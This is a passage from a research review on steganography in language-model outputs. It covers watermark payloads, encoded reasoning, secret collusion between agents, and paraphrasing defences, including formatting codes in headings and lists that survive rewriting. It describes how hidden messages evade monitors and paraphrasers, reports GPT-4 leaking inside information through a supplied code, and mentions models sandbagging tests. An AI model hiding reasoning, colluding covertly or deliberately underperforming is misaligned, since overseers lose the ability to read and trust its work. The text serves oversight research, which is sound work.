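The longer paraphrased text would be strong evidence of a mark, since only about one clean text in 2,900 scores as high, but the decoder would still recover the full payload less than half the time. If the same 800 tokens carried 32 bits, each bit would again have 25 votes, and the decoder would recover all 32 bits in only about one text in 25,000.

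Lampson observed that noise slows a leak but doesn't stop it. A sender can still send a message despite the errors by adding error correction and spreading it over many texts, and Shannon's theory gives the amount that can get through. In this example, paraphrasing reduces the capacity of a 200-token text from about 5.4 bits to 1.25, so about a hundred paraphrased texts could in principle deliver a 128-bit encryption key.

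Newer watermarks get more evidence from each token. *BiMark* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the vocabulary in ten different ways, so each token gives ten votes. It combines each payload bit with secret random bits, which keeps the model's probabilities unchanged on average and so brings the watermark closer to Cachin's ideal. In unaltered texts of 300 tokens, its decoder recovered 98% of the bits of an 8-bit payload and 90% of the bits of a 32-bit one. A long payload is recovered in full much less often than the accuracy per bit suggests. If errors are independent, 90% per bit means that all 32 bits are right in only about 4% of texts. The real share may be higher, because errors probably cluster in the more predictable texts.

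To test robustness, Feng and colleagues replaced some of the words with synonyms and measured how many bits of an 8-bit payload they could still recover:

| Share of words replaced | BiMark, 100 tokens | BiMark, 300 tokens | MPAC, 100 tokens | MPAC, 300 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% | 95% | 77% | 92% |
| 20% | 82% | 90% | 67% | 81% |
| 30% | 70% | 78% | 58% | 68% |

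The MPAC columns use the stronger of the two settings in the test. BiMark is clearly more accurate after editing, but replacing three words in ten still greatly reduces its accuracy. With 78% of bits correct, all eight would be right in about one text in seven, again assuming independent errors. Swapping synonyms keeps the order and structure of the sentences, which a full paraphrase may not, so paraphrasing would probably do more damage.

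*XMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual arrangement. It divides the vocabulary into four parts and favours all of them except the one that stands for the current two bits of the payload. The decoder looks for the part that appears least often. Favouring a larger share of the vocabulary disturbs the writing less but weakens the signal, so XMark compensates by dividing the vocabulary twice with different keys.

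When a model continued news articles, XMark recovered 98.75% of the bits of an 8-bit payload from 150 tokens, compared with 75% for summaries and 76% for stories of the same length. These results suggest that continuing an article is the easier task. The analysis by Kirchenbauer and colleagues also suggests this, because a watermark is easier to embed when the model has several good words to choose from. Translation leaves little choice, and XMark recovered only 65% of the bits of a 16-bit payload from translations, where guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues, who report these results, nevertheless describe continuing an article as the harder task because the next token is less predictable.

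Longer texts allow longer payloads. XMark recovered 93% of a 64-bit payload from 1,000 tokens, and MPAC recovered 86%. But when Xu and colleagues used Dipper to paraphrase texts containing a 16-bit payload, XMark did only about as well as MPAC, and longer texts only slightly improved the accuracy of all four methods they compared. They call paraphrasing a significant open challenge. Dipper dates from 2023, so multi-bit watermarks were still vulnerable in 2026 to a three-year-old paraphraser.

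A payload that the decoder recovers cleanly may still identify the wrong account. *Pin It on Anyone* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) showed that rewriting can replace one account's identifier with another's.

### Words and layout

Paraphrasing a text may leave its layout unchanged, and normalising the layout doesn't change the wording. Suppose the 200-token text in the worked example is a report with twelve bulleted items. Turning every bullet into a hyphen would remove any message in the bullets but barely affect the green-list watermark. Each bullet is a token and sets the green list for the next token, so the change could affect whether up to 24 of the 200 tokens count as green. That would lower z from 4.2 to about 3.7. A paraphraser could replace most of the words and lower z to 1.7, yet copy all twelve bullets exactly, because changing them wouldn't reword the report.

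## Collusion experiments and the case for paraphrasing every message

Research on paraphrasing as a defence began with a worry about single models, not groups of them. Language models answer hard questions better if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. People can oversee a model by reading these steps only if the steps show what the model is working out. A model could instead write ordinary-looking reasoning, encode a different result in its choice of words, and use that result later in the same answer.

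Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, call this encoded reasoning, a term they take from Lanham and colleagues, who had found earlier that year that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning on maths and logic problems made little difference to its answers. If the phrasing had held hidden steps, changing it should have made the answers worse, so the models of that time were probably not hiding steps this way. Paraphrasing might therefore work as a defence against models that do, because it would disrupt the steps hidden in the phrasing.

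Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model could learn at least a simple hidden code. They gave GPT-3.5 political questions from users with short biographies, and the model could infer a user's politics only by working out an election year. When it answered directly, its answers matched the user's politics 54% of the time. After it was trained to encode the election year in its choice of one of 18 opening sentences, they matched 80% of the time, although in two of the six training runs it didn't learn to use the code accurately. Random opening sentences didn't help, so the improvement came from the information encoded in the choice, which was at most 4.2 bits. The model was passing information to itself within a single answer, but Roger and Greenblatt point out that the same skill would let separate instances communicate.

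### How much survives a rewrite

To measure the defence, Roger and Greenblatt gave an encoder a question and a random string of bits, and the encoder hid the bits in its answer. GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answer. A decoder that knew the scheme then tried to recover the bits, and GPT-4 judged the quality of the answer before and after paraphrasing. People designed the encoders and decoders, which could make unlimited calls to language models. If these schemes are at least as good as anything a model would come up with, the number of bits that survive is also an upper limit on what a model could send. That assumption was reasonable in 2023 but is less safe for the models of 2026.

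They estimated capacity as

C = n − f × log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) × log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)),

where n is the length of the message in bits and f is the share of messages that the decoder recovers perfectly. The two subtracted terms are the uncertainty the receiver still has, on the assumption that a failed message comes out as any of the other possible messages with equal probability. For example, a 30-bit message that arrives intact in 8% of answers counts as about 2 bits per answer. A low average is therefore compatible with an occasional long message getting through, which matters if one delivery is enough.

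The formula can also underestimate how much information a scheme transmits, since a decoder that always recovered 29 of the 30 bits would score zero. Roger and Greenblatt checked for this with two other estimates that count partly correct messages, and got similar results.

They tried six schemes, which fall into the following kinds:

| Where the scheme put the message | Kind of channel | Payload |
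|---|---|---:|
| Choice of tokens (two watermarks based on the green list) | Wording | Varied |
| Opening sentence | Wording | 4 bits |
| An age that the chatbot gives for itself | Content | 6 bits |
| Mostly made-up acronyms and names | Content | 30 bits |
| Wherever the model decided to put it | Not fixed | 30 bits |

Some schemes conveyed several bits per answer before paraphrasing, but almost all conveyed fewer than two afterwards. Only the made-up names and the schemes the model chose itself still conveyed more than one bit after paraphrasing, and they also reduced answer quality the most. The shortest answers averaged about 750 bytes, so two bits per answer is 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which fits the paper's headline figure of at most 3 bits per kilobyte. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 128-bit encryption key would need about 43 kilobytes of text, or roughly 7,000 words.

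This result depends on several conditions. The paraphraser was a weaker model than GPT-4, which most of the encoders used, so it was less likely to understand a hidden message and preserve it. In the more successful version of the defence, it was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to the answer. This helps against a chatbot that volunteers its age, because age is relevant to few questions.

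Made-up names are harder to remove because a paraphraser can't easily tell which names matter. In one sample, a story took place in a town whose name was six random letters, and the paraphrase kept the name. Roger and Greenblatt explain the difficulty with a short calculation. Suppose that the receiver and the paraphraser each notice an n-bit message with probability q, independently of each other. The message gets through when the receiver notices it and the paraphraser doesn't, so on average

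n × q × (1 − q)

bits survive. With 30 bits and q at 50%, that is 7.5 bits per answer, and with q at 90% it is still 2.7. They therefore recommend penalising answers that look odd as well as paraphrasing them. In their tests, a model that scored answers for suspiciousness caught the blatant cases, though a version of the scheme adapted to this check still averaged about 2 bits.

None of the six schemes was a fixed formatting code. In one scheme, the model chose its own hiding place and may sometimes have chosen the formatting, but the results for that scheme don't separate formatting from anything else. Roger and Greenblatt also excluded any search for "answer structures" that the paraphraser misses, reasoning that a developer could close such gaps by training the paraphraser after fixing the weights of the model it guards. They left that training to future work, so their limit assumes a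 better paraphraser than the one they used.

The paraphraser was told to change the format as well as the phrasing, but one of the published samples suggests that this had a limited effect. The original answer lists ten benefits of exercise, and the paraphrase rewords nearly every line, so that "Helps manage weight" becomes "Assists in weight management". But it keeps the numbered list, the short title and colon at the start of each item, and the order of all ten items. If the benefits are interchangeable, there are 3.6 million ways to order them, enough to encode 21.8 bits. In another sample, the paraphraser merged separate lines of working into paragraphs. Two samples are too few to show how often the paraphraser keeps the original format, but they show that telling it to change the format doesn't guarantee that it will.

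### From one model to a group

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, extended the problem to several agents. They define collusion as agents coordinating in ways that depart from the rules their designer intended. In secret collusion, the agents coordinate through messages hidden in innocent-looking communication. Their threat model gives the monitor access to every channel between the agents. The monitor may be passive or active, and a more powerful one can also inspect the agents' internal states.

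Agents can have an incentive to collude secretly without wishing to deceive. Motwani and colleagues divide each agent's score into a main goal, such as making money on investments, and conditions on how to reach it, such as not committing fraud. Suppose honest work scores 10, collusion adds 3, and getting caught subtracts 5. Agents that collude openly then score 8, and agents that collude secretly score 13. Training that rewards high scores would favour secret collusion, even if the designer didn't intend it.

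Motwani and colleagues conclude that honest work always scores higher than open collusion, but their conditions don't guarantee this. If the penalty for getting caught were 2 instead of 5, open collusion would score 11, compared with 10 for honest work. Secret collusion scores highest in both cases because they assume that nobody detects it. If the monitor detects it with probability p, its expected score in the first example is 13 − 5p, which is higher than the score for honest work only when p is below 60%. A monitor can therefore remove the incentive to collude without catching every hidden message, provided the penalty is large enough.

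Whether models could collude is a separate question. Motwani and colleagues tested several, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on the skills that collusion would need. GPT-4 achieved the following:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| Two copies pick the same number | about 50% |
| Two copies name the same simple coding scheme | 56% |
| Two copies describe the same complex scheme | 16% |
| Two copies write matching programs to encode and decode | 22% |
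| A sender gets a hidden message to a receiver past an overseer | about 26% |

In the first four tasks, the copies could not communicate, so they had to rely on a shared default. Identical weights helped two instances settle on the same answer, but much less when the answer had several parts. Randomness in the choice of words had no consistent effect. With randomness at its minimum, the rates for the three coding tasks were 40%, 20% and 40%.

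Agreeing on the name of a scheme falls far short of agreeing on where in an ordinary text to hide a message. The copies also tended to pick famous methods, which a monitor could also guess. In the pair of sample answers that Motwani and colleagues print for the simple task, the copies chose different methods, one a modern encryption standard and the other a cipher that shifts each letter by three places.

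Another experiment tested whether GPT-4 would use a code. The model had inside information about a company and was told not to reveal it. It refused to give investment advice based on this information until the experimenters supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer supposedly lacked. It then passed the information on. An instruction to keep a secret may therefore fail once a private channel is available, although the model didn't have to devise this channel from nothing.

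*Secret Collusion*, a September 2024 blog post by Schroeder de Witt, Motwani and others, describes a test in which the models got less help. Two models had to agree on a job applicant, and only one of them knew which university the applicant had attended. They understood that they should avoid mentioning the university in front of the overseer, but neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 learned to hide that single bit of information in a message.

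When the tests included an overseer, it was the same model as the colluding agents, and stronger models got past it more often. Motwani and colleagues still judged that monitoring and ordinary security measures would probably contain the risk from the models they had tested. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the increase in success with stronger models is more informative than the success rates themselves.

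### What an ideal paraphraser leaves

Motwani and colleagues also proved a limit on how much hidden information can survive paraphrasing. They treat writing as two steps, in which a model chooses what to say and then chooses a text that says it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and picks a new text at random from all those that express it. The new text then depends on the hidden message only through the meaning, so it can't convey more bits of that message than the entropy of the meaning. For instance, a writer who can choose among eight equally suitable examples can still send three bits.

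*Secret Collusion* illustrates this with an agent that chooses whether to talk about birds or horses. A paraphraser might replace "pigeon" with "dove", but it wouldn't change the subject from birds to horses. Removing that choice would require knowing whether the agent had a good reason to talk about birds, which is often impossible because the reason may be something only the agent has seen.

The proof assumes that the paraphraser replaces the whole text, including its formatting. Suppose a real paraphraser replaces the words but copies the formatting exactly. The new text now depends on the hidden message through both, and the limit becomes

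H(meaning) + H(formatting | meaning).

The second term is the uncertainty about the formatting that remains once the meaning is fixed. It is about 3.6 bits in the earlier example, where the list marker, the heading capitalization, and bold or plain key terms are each chosen once for the whole document.

### What rewriting costs a team

Paraphrasing is of little use as a defence if it ruins the agents' work. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which several language-model agents write software by exchanging messages. The agents built five small games, ten times each under three conditions: no paraphrasing, paraphrasing that ignored the context, and paraphrasing that took it into account.

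| Result, out of 50 runs | No paraphrasing | Context-free | Context-aware |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Partial success | 19 | 16 | 14 |
| Failure | 16 | 30 | 33 |

Even with only 50 runs per condition, a gap as large as the one between 15 successes and 4 would occur only about one time in a hundred if paraphrasing made no difference and the runs were independent. The gap between 4 and 3 could easily be due to chance, so the test provides no evidence that context helped.

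Much of the drop comes from Painter, which succeeded seven times without paraphrasing, never with the context-free version and once with the context-aware one. The other four games together went from 8 successes in 40 runs to 4 with the context-free version and 2 with the context-aware one, which is much weaker evidence. But these counts leave out partial successes. Poker never fully succeeded, but it partly worked in seven of ten runs without paraphrasing and failed in all twenty runs with it. The harm therefore seems real, though its size probably varies a lot between tasks.

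The drop suggests that agents need details from one another that paraphrasing can lose. If one agent names a function "draw_line" and the paraphraser renames it, the next agent may write code that calls a function that doesn't exist. *Secret Collusion* points to a related problem, which is that the sender continues to work from its original message while the receiver works from the paraphrase, so their records of the conversation increasingly differ. The counts alone can't show which of these problems made the games fail.

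Paraphrasing can easily change a detail. In one of Roger and Greenblatt's samples, a model answering a question about drawing two cards multiplied 1/52 by 1/4 and got 1/20. The paraphraser wrote 1/208, the correct product, although the answer to the question is 1/52. A reader might see this as a small improvement, but two agents that had to use the same number would now disagree.

Paraphrasing did less harm in Roger and Greenblatt's own tests, where the model answered one question at a time. The quality score fell by 8% on general questions and only slightly on maths problems. The maths score measured how good the reasoning looked rather than whether the final answer was right, so some errors that matter to a team would not have lowered it. At 2023 prices and speeds, the paraphraser added about 5% to the cost of using GPT-4 and 50% to the waiting time.

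A software team may need certain formatting, such as the indentation in Python code. A paraphraser that doesn't change layout is safer for the team's work, but it also leaves a formatting channel open.

### The argument in five premises

The case for paraphrasing every message between agents rests on five premises:

1. Every message between the agents goes through the paraphraser.
2. The paraphraser rewrites everything that could carry a hidden message, apart from the meaning.
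3. The paraphraser's own choices don't reproduce the hidden message.
4. The meaning has room for only a few hidden bits.
5. The agents can still do their work with the rewritten messages.

If all five are true, cooperating instances can work together while exchanging very little in secret.

A developer can largely ensure that messages go through the paraphraser by controlling the system the agents run in. But agents also communicate through shared files, code and web pages, which a developer may not think of as messages.

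The paraphraser should be unable to read the code, or at least have no reason to preserve it, so that its choices are independent of the hidden message. Roger and Greenblatt's answer was to use a weaker model. But a weaker model may be unable to determine whether two steps in a program can be safely swapped, or to replace a large prime number used for encryption with another. This problem will arise more often as the gap between the two models widens. Roger and Greenblatt suggest discouraging the stronger model from making choices that the paraphraser can't safely change, for instance by penalising it when it doesn't use a standard example.

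Later results also weigh against relying on paraphrasing alone. Mathew and colleagues (2025) found that hidden codes can survive paraphrasing if optimisation has adapted them to it. Skaf and colleagues, cited by Anwar and colleagues, found that models can learn to encode their reasoning when training supervises it, and can generalise what they learn. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), rewriting the messages reduced hidden communication between agents but didn't end it.

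How much a model can hide in the meaning of its messages depends on the task. *Secret Collusion* reports that ChatDev's messages left little choice of meaning, presumably because building a specified game is constrained, and suggests that free conversation would leave more. Even a few hidden bits may be too many, since Roger and Greenblatt's limit still allows a one-bit message, such as a yes or no, in about a third of a kilobyte of text.

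The ChatDev test is the main evidence that agents can't still do their work when every message is paraphrased. Paraphrasing could still work for agents that exchange general advice or summaries, where the exact words matter less.

Formatting puts the second premise in doubt, because a paraphraser can replace the words and still copy the headings and lists. Roger and Greenblatt's limit of about 2 bits per answer doesn't resolve this doubt, because they didn't test a fixed formatting code. If the paraphraser kept the three document-wide choices in the example above, those alone would exceed the limit. Experiments like the one by Anwar and colleagues on the headings and lists in loan summaries can test whether it keeps them.

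## Heading case and list style in loan summaries, tested against two paraphrasers

Anwar and colleagues tested whether a formatting channel survives paraphrasing. They trained a language model to hide one bit in the headings or lists of a short document, had a model rewrite the document, and counted how often the intended reader could still recover the bit. They also tested wording and content channels on the same kind of document, so the three can be compared.

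### One bit per summary

Farquhar and colleagues devised an artificial loan office in 2025. A model reads a loan application and summarizes the facts that matter for the decision. In a separate run, the same model sees only the summary and accepts or rejects the application. The correct answers are deliberately unfair, as they accept all English applicants and reject all Welsh ones. An applicant's finances predict the correct answer only about 70% of the time, so doing better requires knowing the applicant's nationality, which the summaries never state.

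The nationality is therefore the payload. For each of six channels, Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned an open 30-billion-parameter model to both write and read the summaries. The model learned the code from examples that contained it, without being given the rule in its instructions. The writing and reading runs stand in for two instances of one model.

The formatting channels were heading case (capitals or lower case) and list style (numbers or dashes). The wording channels were the choice between "employment" and "job", and between active and passive sentences. One content channel was the choice between a neutral summary and a sceptical memo that raised topics missing from the application, such as credit history. The other was the choice between a favourable and an unfavourable interpretation of the same education and career.

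Two paraphrasers then rewrote 1,000 new summaries per channel, once each. Both were the original model without the extra training, and they differed only in their instructions. The mild paraphraser had to reword the text and keep every detail. The aggressive one had to keep the meaning and replace anything else that might hide a message. These are the average results of three training runs per channel:

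| What varied | Kind of channel | Correct, original | Correct, mild rewrite | Correct, aggressive rewrite |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Case of headings | Formatting | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed list | Formatting | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Wording | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | Wording | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | Content | 100% | 100% | 95% |
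| Favourable or unfavourable reading | Content | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Guessing gives about 50%, because half the applicants are English and half are Welsh.

### What survived

The heading code survived the mild paraphraser completely, and the list code almost completely, even though more than 40% of the pairs of neighbouring words in the paraphrased summaries for these two channels were new. After the same paraphraser, the code in active and passive sentences could be read no better than by guessing. A paraphraser can therefore destroy one wording channel and still copy the formatting.

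If the reader's errors are equally common in both directions, 96% accuracy corresponds to about 0.76 bits per summary. A sender could deliver a 128-bit encryption key in 128 summaries with the heading code, or in about 170 with the list code and suitable error correction.

The aggressive paraphraser removed much more. By the same calculation, 61% corresponds to about 0.04 bits and 74% to about 0.17. These figures may be too high, because the applicants' finances also point to the right answer. A reader that had lost the code but made some use of the finances could score up to about 70% with no hidden message. The model trained on active and passive sentences clearly didn't use the finances, since it fell to 50% when its code disappeared, but the other models may have learned to use them a little, so the table alone can't show how much of the 61% and 74% comes from formatting.

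The receiver's 38% accuracy on "employment" versus "job" is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been following a misleading signal. The paraphraser probably avoided repeating the original word and sometimes chose the other one instead. In one published sample, the paraphrase of a summary that used "employment" throughout contained the phrase "present job". A receiver that reversed its answers would be right 62% of the time, so some of the message survived the paraphrasing.

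Neither paraphraser affected the content channels much, as one would expect of a rewrite that preserves meaning. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) similarly reports that, in chains of thought, a code in the high-level pattern of the reasoning survived paraphrasing better than a comparable code in keywords. The models mostly reached the same final answers as they did without a code.

### Instructions about formatting

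Anwar and colleagues published the instructions for both paraphrasers, which explain part of the result. The mild version, which comes from a study of mathematical reasoning, requires the paraphraser to keep the exact structure of the original, but also to use numbered lists and no bullet points. It includes nothing about capital letters, so it is unsurprising that the heading code survived.

The paraphraser seems to have followed the instruction to keep the structure, so the list code did not disappear as expected. Numbering every list would have erased the code by making all the summaries look alike. If the paraphraser left numbered lists alone and the reader judged each list only by whether it was numbered or dashed, an accuracy of 96% means that the paraphraser numbered only about 8% of the dashed lists. The published samples include one dashed list that the mild paraphraser numbered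 and another that it left dashed.

The aggressive paraphraser's instructions list unusual capitals and line breaks as possible hiding places and call for conventional capitalisation, but they don't mention list markers. The paraphraser did not always follow the instruction on capitals. In one sample, it reworded most of a lower-case summary but kept it entirely in lower case. In another, it capitalised the first section normally, dropped the second and left the last in lower case.

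Anwar and colleagues do not explain why the list code still gave 74% after the aggressive rewrite. In the two samples from that channel, the paraphraser turned dashed lists into plain paragraphs, which ought to remove the signal. The paraphraser may have removed dashes more reliably than numbers. If every dashed list lost its dashes, half of the numbered lists kept their numbers, and the reader assumed that any text without numbers had been a dashed list, the reader would be right 75% of the time. We can't check this against the published samples because none of them starts with a numbered list. The applicants' finances could also account for much of the 74%.

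### What a fixed rule would do

A fixed rule would be a simpler way to standardise headings and bullets than a language model. Putting every heading in the same case and starting every list item with the same marker would remove any signal from these two features. This is an inference from the design, since Anwar and colleagues don't report trying such a rule, and both defences in their six-channel test are language models.

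The published samples suggest that the rule would need to cover more than the headings. The writing model was supposed to vary only the case of its headings, but in both lower-case samples it wrote the whole summary in lower case. If the rule changed only the headings, the reader could still use the case of the body text. Training may also have produced other side effects, such as a difference in length between numbered and dashed summaries. A full test would therefore apply the rule and then train a new reader on the normalised summaries to see whether it could still infer the nationality.

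### Errors from rewriting

The aggressive paraphraser also changed facts that the loan decision depended on. Anwar and colleagues had the original model compare 100 pairs of original and paraphrased summaries for each channel. It rated the content as preserved in 97% of pairs for the mild paraphraser and 84% for the aggressive one. The lowest rate was 76%, for the "employment" and "job" summaries, which the aggressive paraphraser also reworded most.

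Some of the errors would matter to any lender. One applicant's annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses. Twelve years in a job became "a decade and a half", and in another summary eight years became a decade. One rewrite left out the applicant's income, expenses and requested loan, which were the only dollar amounts in the original. Another left out a whole section on employment.

The model that wrote the paraphrases also judged the pairs, and it was sometimes too strict. It marked one summary as degraded even though the paraphrase kept the applicant's degree, occupation, years of work and all three dollar amounts, with the amounts written out in words. The true rate of serious errors is therefore probably below 16%, although an agent that expects digits could have trouble with "twenty-five thousand four hundred forty-five dollars".

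Anwar and colleagues also measured the damage without relying on this judge. They trained a reader on summaries with no hidden code and tested it on 2,000 others before and after paraphrasing. Its overall accuracy fell from 69% to 67% after the mild rewrite and 66% after the aggressive one. After the aggressive rewrite, its accuracy rose from 71% to 74% on applicants who should have been accepted but fell from 67% to 59% on those who should have been rejected. The overall figure partly hides this second change because the first offsets some of it. The reader approved more people because vaguer language had hidden bad news such as high expenses.

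### The steganographic gap

The receiver's accuracy can fall either because the paraphraser removed the code or because it garbled the facts. To tell these causes apart, Anwar and colleagues compare the receiver with an ordinary reader that is equally able but doesn't know the code. They call their measure the steganographic gap.

Choose a task and a way of scoring it, such as the percentage of correct loan decisions. A reader's gain from a text is its best average score with the text minus its best average score without it:

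gain = U(with text) − U(without text).

The gap is the difference between the two gains:

gap = receiver's gain − ordinary reader's gain.

In the list channel, for example, both readers would get about 50% of the decisions right without a summary. With the original summary, the receiver gets 100% right and the ordinary reader 66%. Their gains are 50 and 16 percentage points, a gap of 34 points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.68, meaning that about two thirds of the receiver's gain was unavailable to the ordinary reader.

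A monitor can measure the gap without knowing the code or what normal text looks like, so it might detect even a hidden message that is perfectly secure by Cachin's definition.

These are the gaps for the six channels, in percentage points:

| What varied | Ordinary reader, original text | Gap, original | Gap, mild rewrite | Gap, aggressive rewrite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Case of headings | 48% | 52 | 51 | 13 |
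| Numbered or dashed list | 66% | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| "Employment" or "job" | 73% | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Active or passive voice | 74% | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Neutral summary or sceptical memo | 52% | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading | 72% | 28 | 29 | 30 |

In the original summaries, all six codes produced a clear gap in accuracy over an ordinary reader. After the aggressive rewrite, the list code's accuracy was 74%, only 8 points above an ordinary reader's, which suggests that most of that accuracy didn't depend on the code.

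The 52-point gap for heading case is too high. The ordinary reader had trained on short, bulleted summaries, but the ones with coded headings were long and analytical, so it accepted almost every applicant. When Anwar and colleagues asked it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap to about 35 points. They don't give a corrected figure for the aggressive rewrite. If the ordinary reader would again score about 65%, it would do better than the receiver, which scored 61%, and the 13-point gap in the table may come entirely from the ordinary reader's difficulty with the style.

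The same remedy didn't help with the sceptical memos. These contained the applicant's real finances along with made-up grounds for concern that only the receiver knew to ignore, so the gap for these memos reflects misleading content as well as a hidden bit.

The negative values mean that the receiver did worse than the ordinary reader. Under the definition, this shouldn't happen with two equally able readers, because the receiver could always ignore the code and judge the finances. But the experiment measured one trained receiver, not the best possible one, and that receiver had learned to rely on the code and did badly without it. A negative gap shows that this receiver could no longer use its code. The text may still have contained a trace of the message, as the reversed answers for "employment" and "job" illustrate.

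A paraphraser can also close the gap by making the hidden message readable. In another experiment, a model tracked a series of coin flips using code words for heads and tails. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser to reduce the gap without changing the receiver's answers, and it learned to replace the code words with the ordinary ones. The receiver's gain stayed at 51 points, the ordinary reader's rose from about 4 to 48, and the normalised gap fell from 0.93 to 0.06. A paraphraser trained only to preserve the answers barely changed the gap. This approach keeps the useful content and makes it visible to a monitor, but the training requires tasks with known answers and a receiver that already uses the code.

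### Choosing the task and the reader

The gap depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues show this with a simple cipher that replaces letters but leaves numbers alone. When they applied it to worked maths solutions, the gap was close to zero because an ordinary reader could still find the answers from the numbers. When the task was to notice a sentence in which the model mentioned that it was being tested, the gap was large. A monitor who had checked only the maths would have missed this gap. Similarly, a hidden message about an applicant's nationality would produce no gap if the monitor tested readers on the applicant's age, unless the two were related.

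Testing more tasks helps, but no finite list of tasks can detect every hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any such list, a random bit unrelated to all the tasks can be used to construct a hidden message that produces no gap on any of them. They also prove that adding tasks never increases the number of undetected messages.

A message can also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the hidden bit encodes whether the right answer will match tomorrow's coin toss. A test today would find no gap between the receiver and an ordinary reader, but after the toss the receiver can work out the answer and the ordinary reader still can't. A test should therefore give the readers the same information the agents will have in their real work, which is difficult if the agents use the web or other changing sources. A receiver might also do badly on purpose during a test,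 which would make the gap look smaller.

The choice of reader matters as much. If the ordinary reader is less able than the receiver, it will gain less even from a text that contains no code, and the monitor will raise a false alarm. If the ordinary reader is good enough to work out the code, the gap in what they gain disappears.

Another loan experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They used rewards to train a smaller model to describe some applicants more warmly than others. A copy without this training read the summaries just as well as the trained model. Both made about 88% of decisions correctly, so there was no positive gap, because anyone can recognise a warm tone. The favourable and unfavourable summaries in the six-channel experiment used a similar signal but had a gap of 28 points. The ordinary reader in that experiment had trained on summaries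 in which the finances were the only reliable guide, and it had probably learned to give tone little weight. The two experiments used different models and summaries, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it would be a mistake to treat the 28-point gap as a fixed property of the text.

For cooperating instances, an obvious choice of ordinary reader is a copy of the same model from before the training that might have produced a code. This copy has similar abilities and habits, and the monitor can give it the same message. But the monitor must be able to replay the message safely and see its effect during the test, which is easier when the message informs a loan decision than when an agent may act on it weeks later.

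### The paraphrase-and-distil test

The results for headings and lists also cast doubt on a test that the AI company Anthropic uses to check whether its models hide steps in their reasoning. Roger described the test in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025), where "scratchpad" means chain of thought. In Roger's example, a model hides a step by choosing a bulleted or a numbered list to store one bit of information, which it uses later in the same scratchpad.

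The test has three steps:

1. Collect scratchpads that led to correct answers, and have another model paraphrase them.
2. Take two copies of the base model, meaning the model as it was before it learned to reason in this way. Train one to imitate the original scratchpads and the other to imitate the paraphrases. Training a model to imitate another model's output is known as distillation.
3. Compare the copies on new problems. If hidden steps were important and the paraphraser removed them, the copy that learned from paraphrases should do worse.

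Roger used 10,000 maths scratchpads from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found almost no difference in performance between the copies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same test with 11,000 scratchpads, a newer paraphraser and harder maths problems. The copies again performed about equally well. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its scratchpads on maths tasks.

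That conclusion follows only if the paraphraser removed any code that was present. The mild paraphraser in the loan experiment, whose instructions were adapted from Roger's, left the heading code intact and the list code nearly intact. If the original scratchpads contained a similar code, both copies could have learned it and performed equally well. Equal performance could therefore mean that there was no code, that a code survived paraphrasing, or that the base model couldn't learn the code from the examples, so neither copy had it.

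A difference between the copies would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have removed a code or damaged the reasoning, as the aggressive paraphraser damaged the loan figures.

Roger anticipated part of this objection, conceding in a footnote that a paraphraser might change the presentation too little, or change it in a way that a reader can reverse. In the post's comments, Roger explained that swapping bulleted and numbered lists would leave the code working, while always using one style would break it. The latter is normalisation, though Roger relied on a language model to do it.

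Roger also estimated how much the test could have missed. Judging from the paraphrases, Roger thought it very likely that the paraphraser had broken at least 20% of the link between presentation and meaning. In that case, hidden steps could account for at most five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points of accuracy. Since reasoning in the scratchpad improved accuracy by more than 50 points, hidden steps could explain only a small part of the benefit.

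The limit for Roger's test depends heavily on the 20% figure. In the loan summaries, the mild paraphraser removed none of the receiver's advantage over guessing in the heading channel and only 8% of it in the list channel. If the paraphraser in Roger's test had also removed just 8%, the same reasoning would give a limit of about 17 points instead of 7. If it had removed nothing, there would be no limit. Roger used a different model as the paraphraser, and maths scratchpads differ from loan summaries, so the real share may well have been above 20%. Measuring it would be better, for instance by planting a known list code in some scratchpads and checking whether it survives paraphrasing.

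Anthropic also makes the narrower claim that whatever the paraphraser didn't preserve contributed little to the model's performance. The loan experiment is consistent with this claim, but it undermines inferring from it that there was no encoded content, at least in headings and lists, because a paraphraser may preserve codes there.

Anwar and colleagues recommend measuring the gap directly instead. This avoids trusting a paraphraser, but it brings back the problem of choosing a task and a reader. If the model is among the most capable, it may be hard to find an equally able reader that certainly doesn't know the code. An earlier version of the model is the natural choice, but if it is worse at maths, it will gain less from the scratchpads whether or not they contain a code.

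In the loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues planted simple codes, each of which used a single feature and worked perfectly before paraphrasing. They did not run the full test of training new models on the paraphrased summaries. They note that a code that emerged on its own during training might be noisier and easier for a paraphraser to destroy, and that a real model might combine several channels. Their results show that paraphrasing can leave a formatting code in place, so an untested paraphraser is not a reliable defence. The results don't show how likely a model is to develop such a code without this kind of training.

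## Can current models write and read formatting codes?

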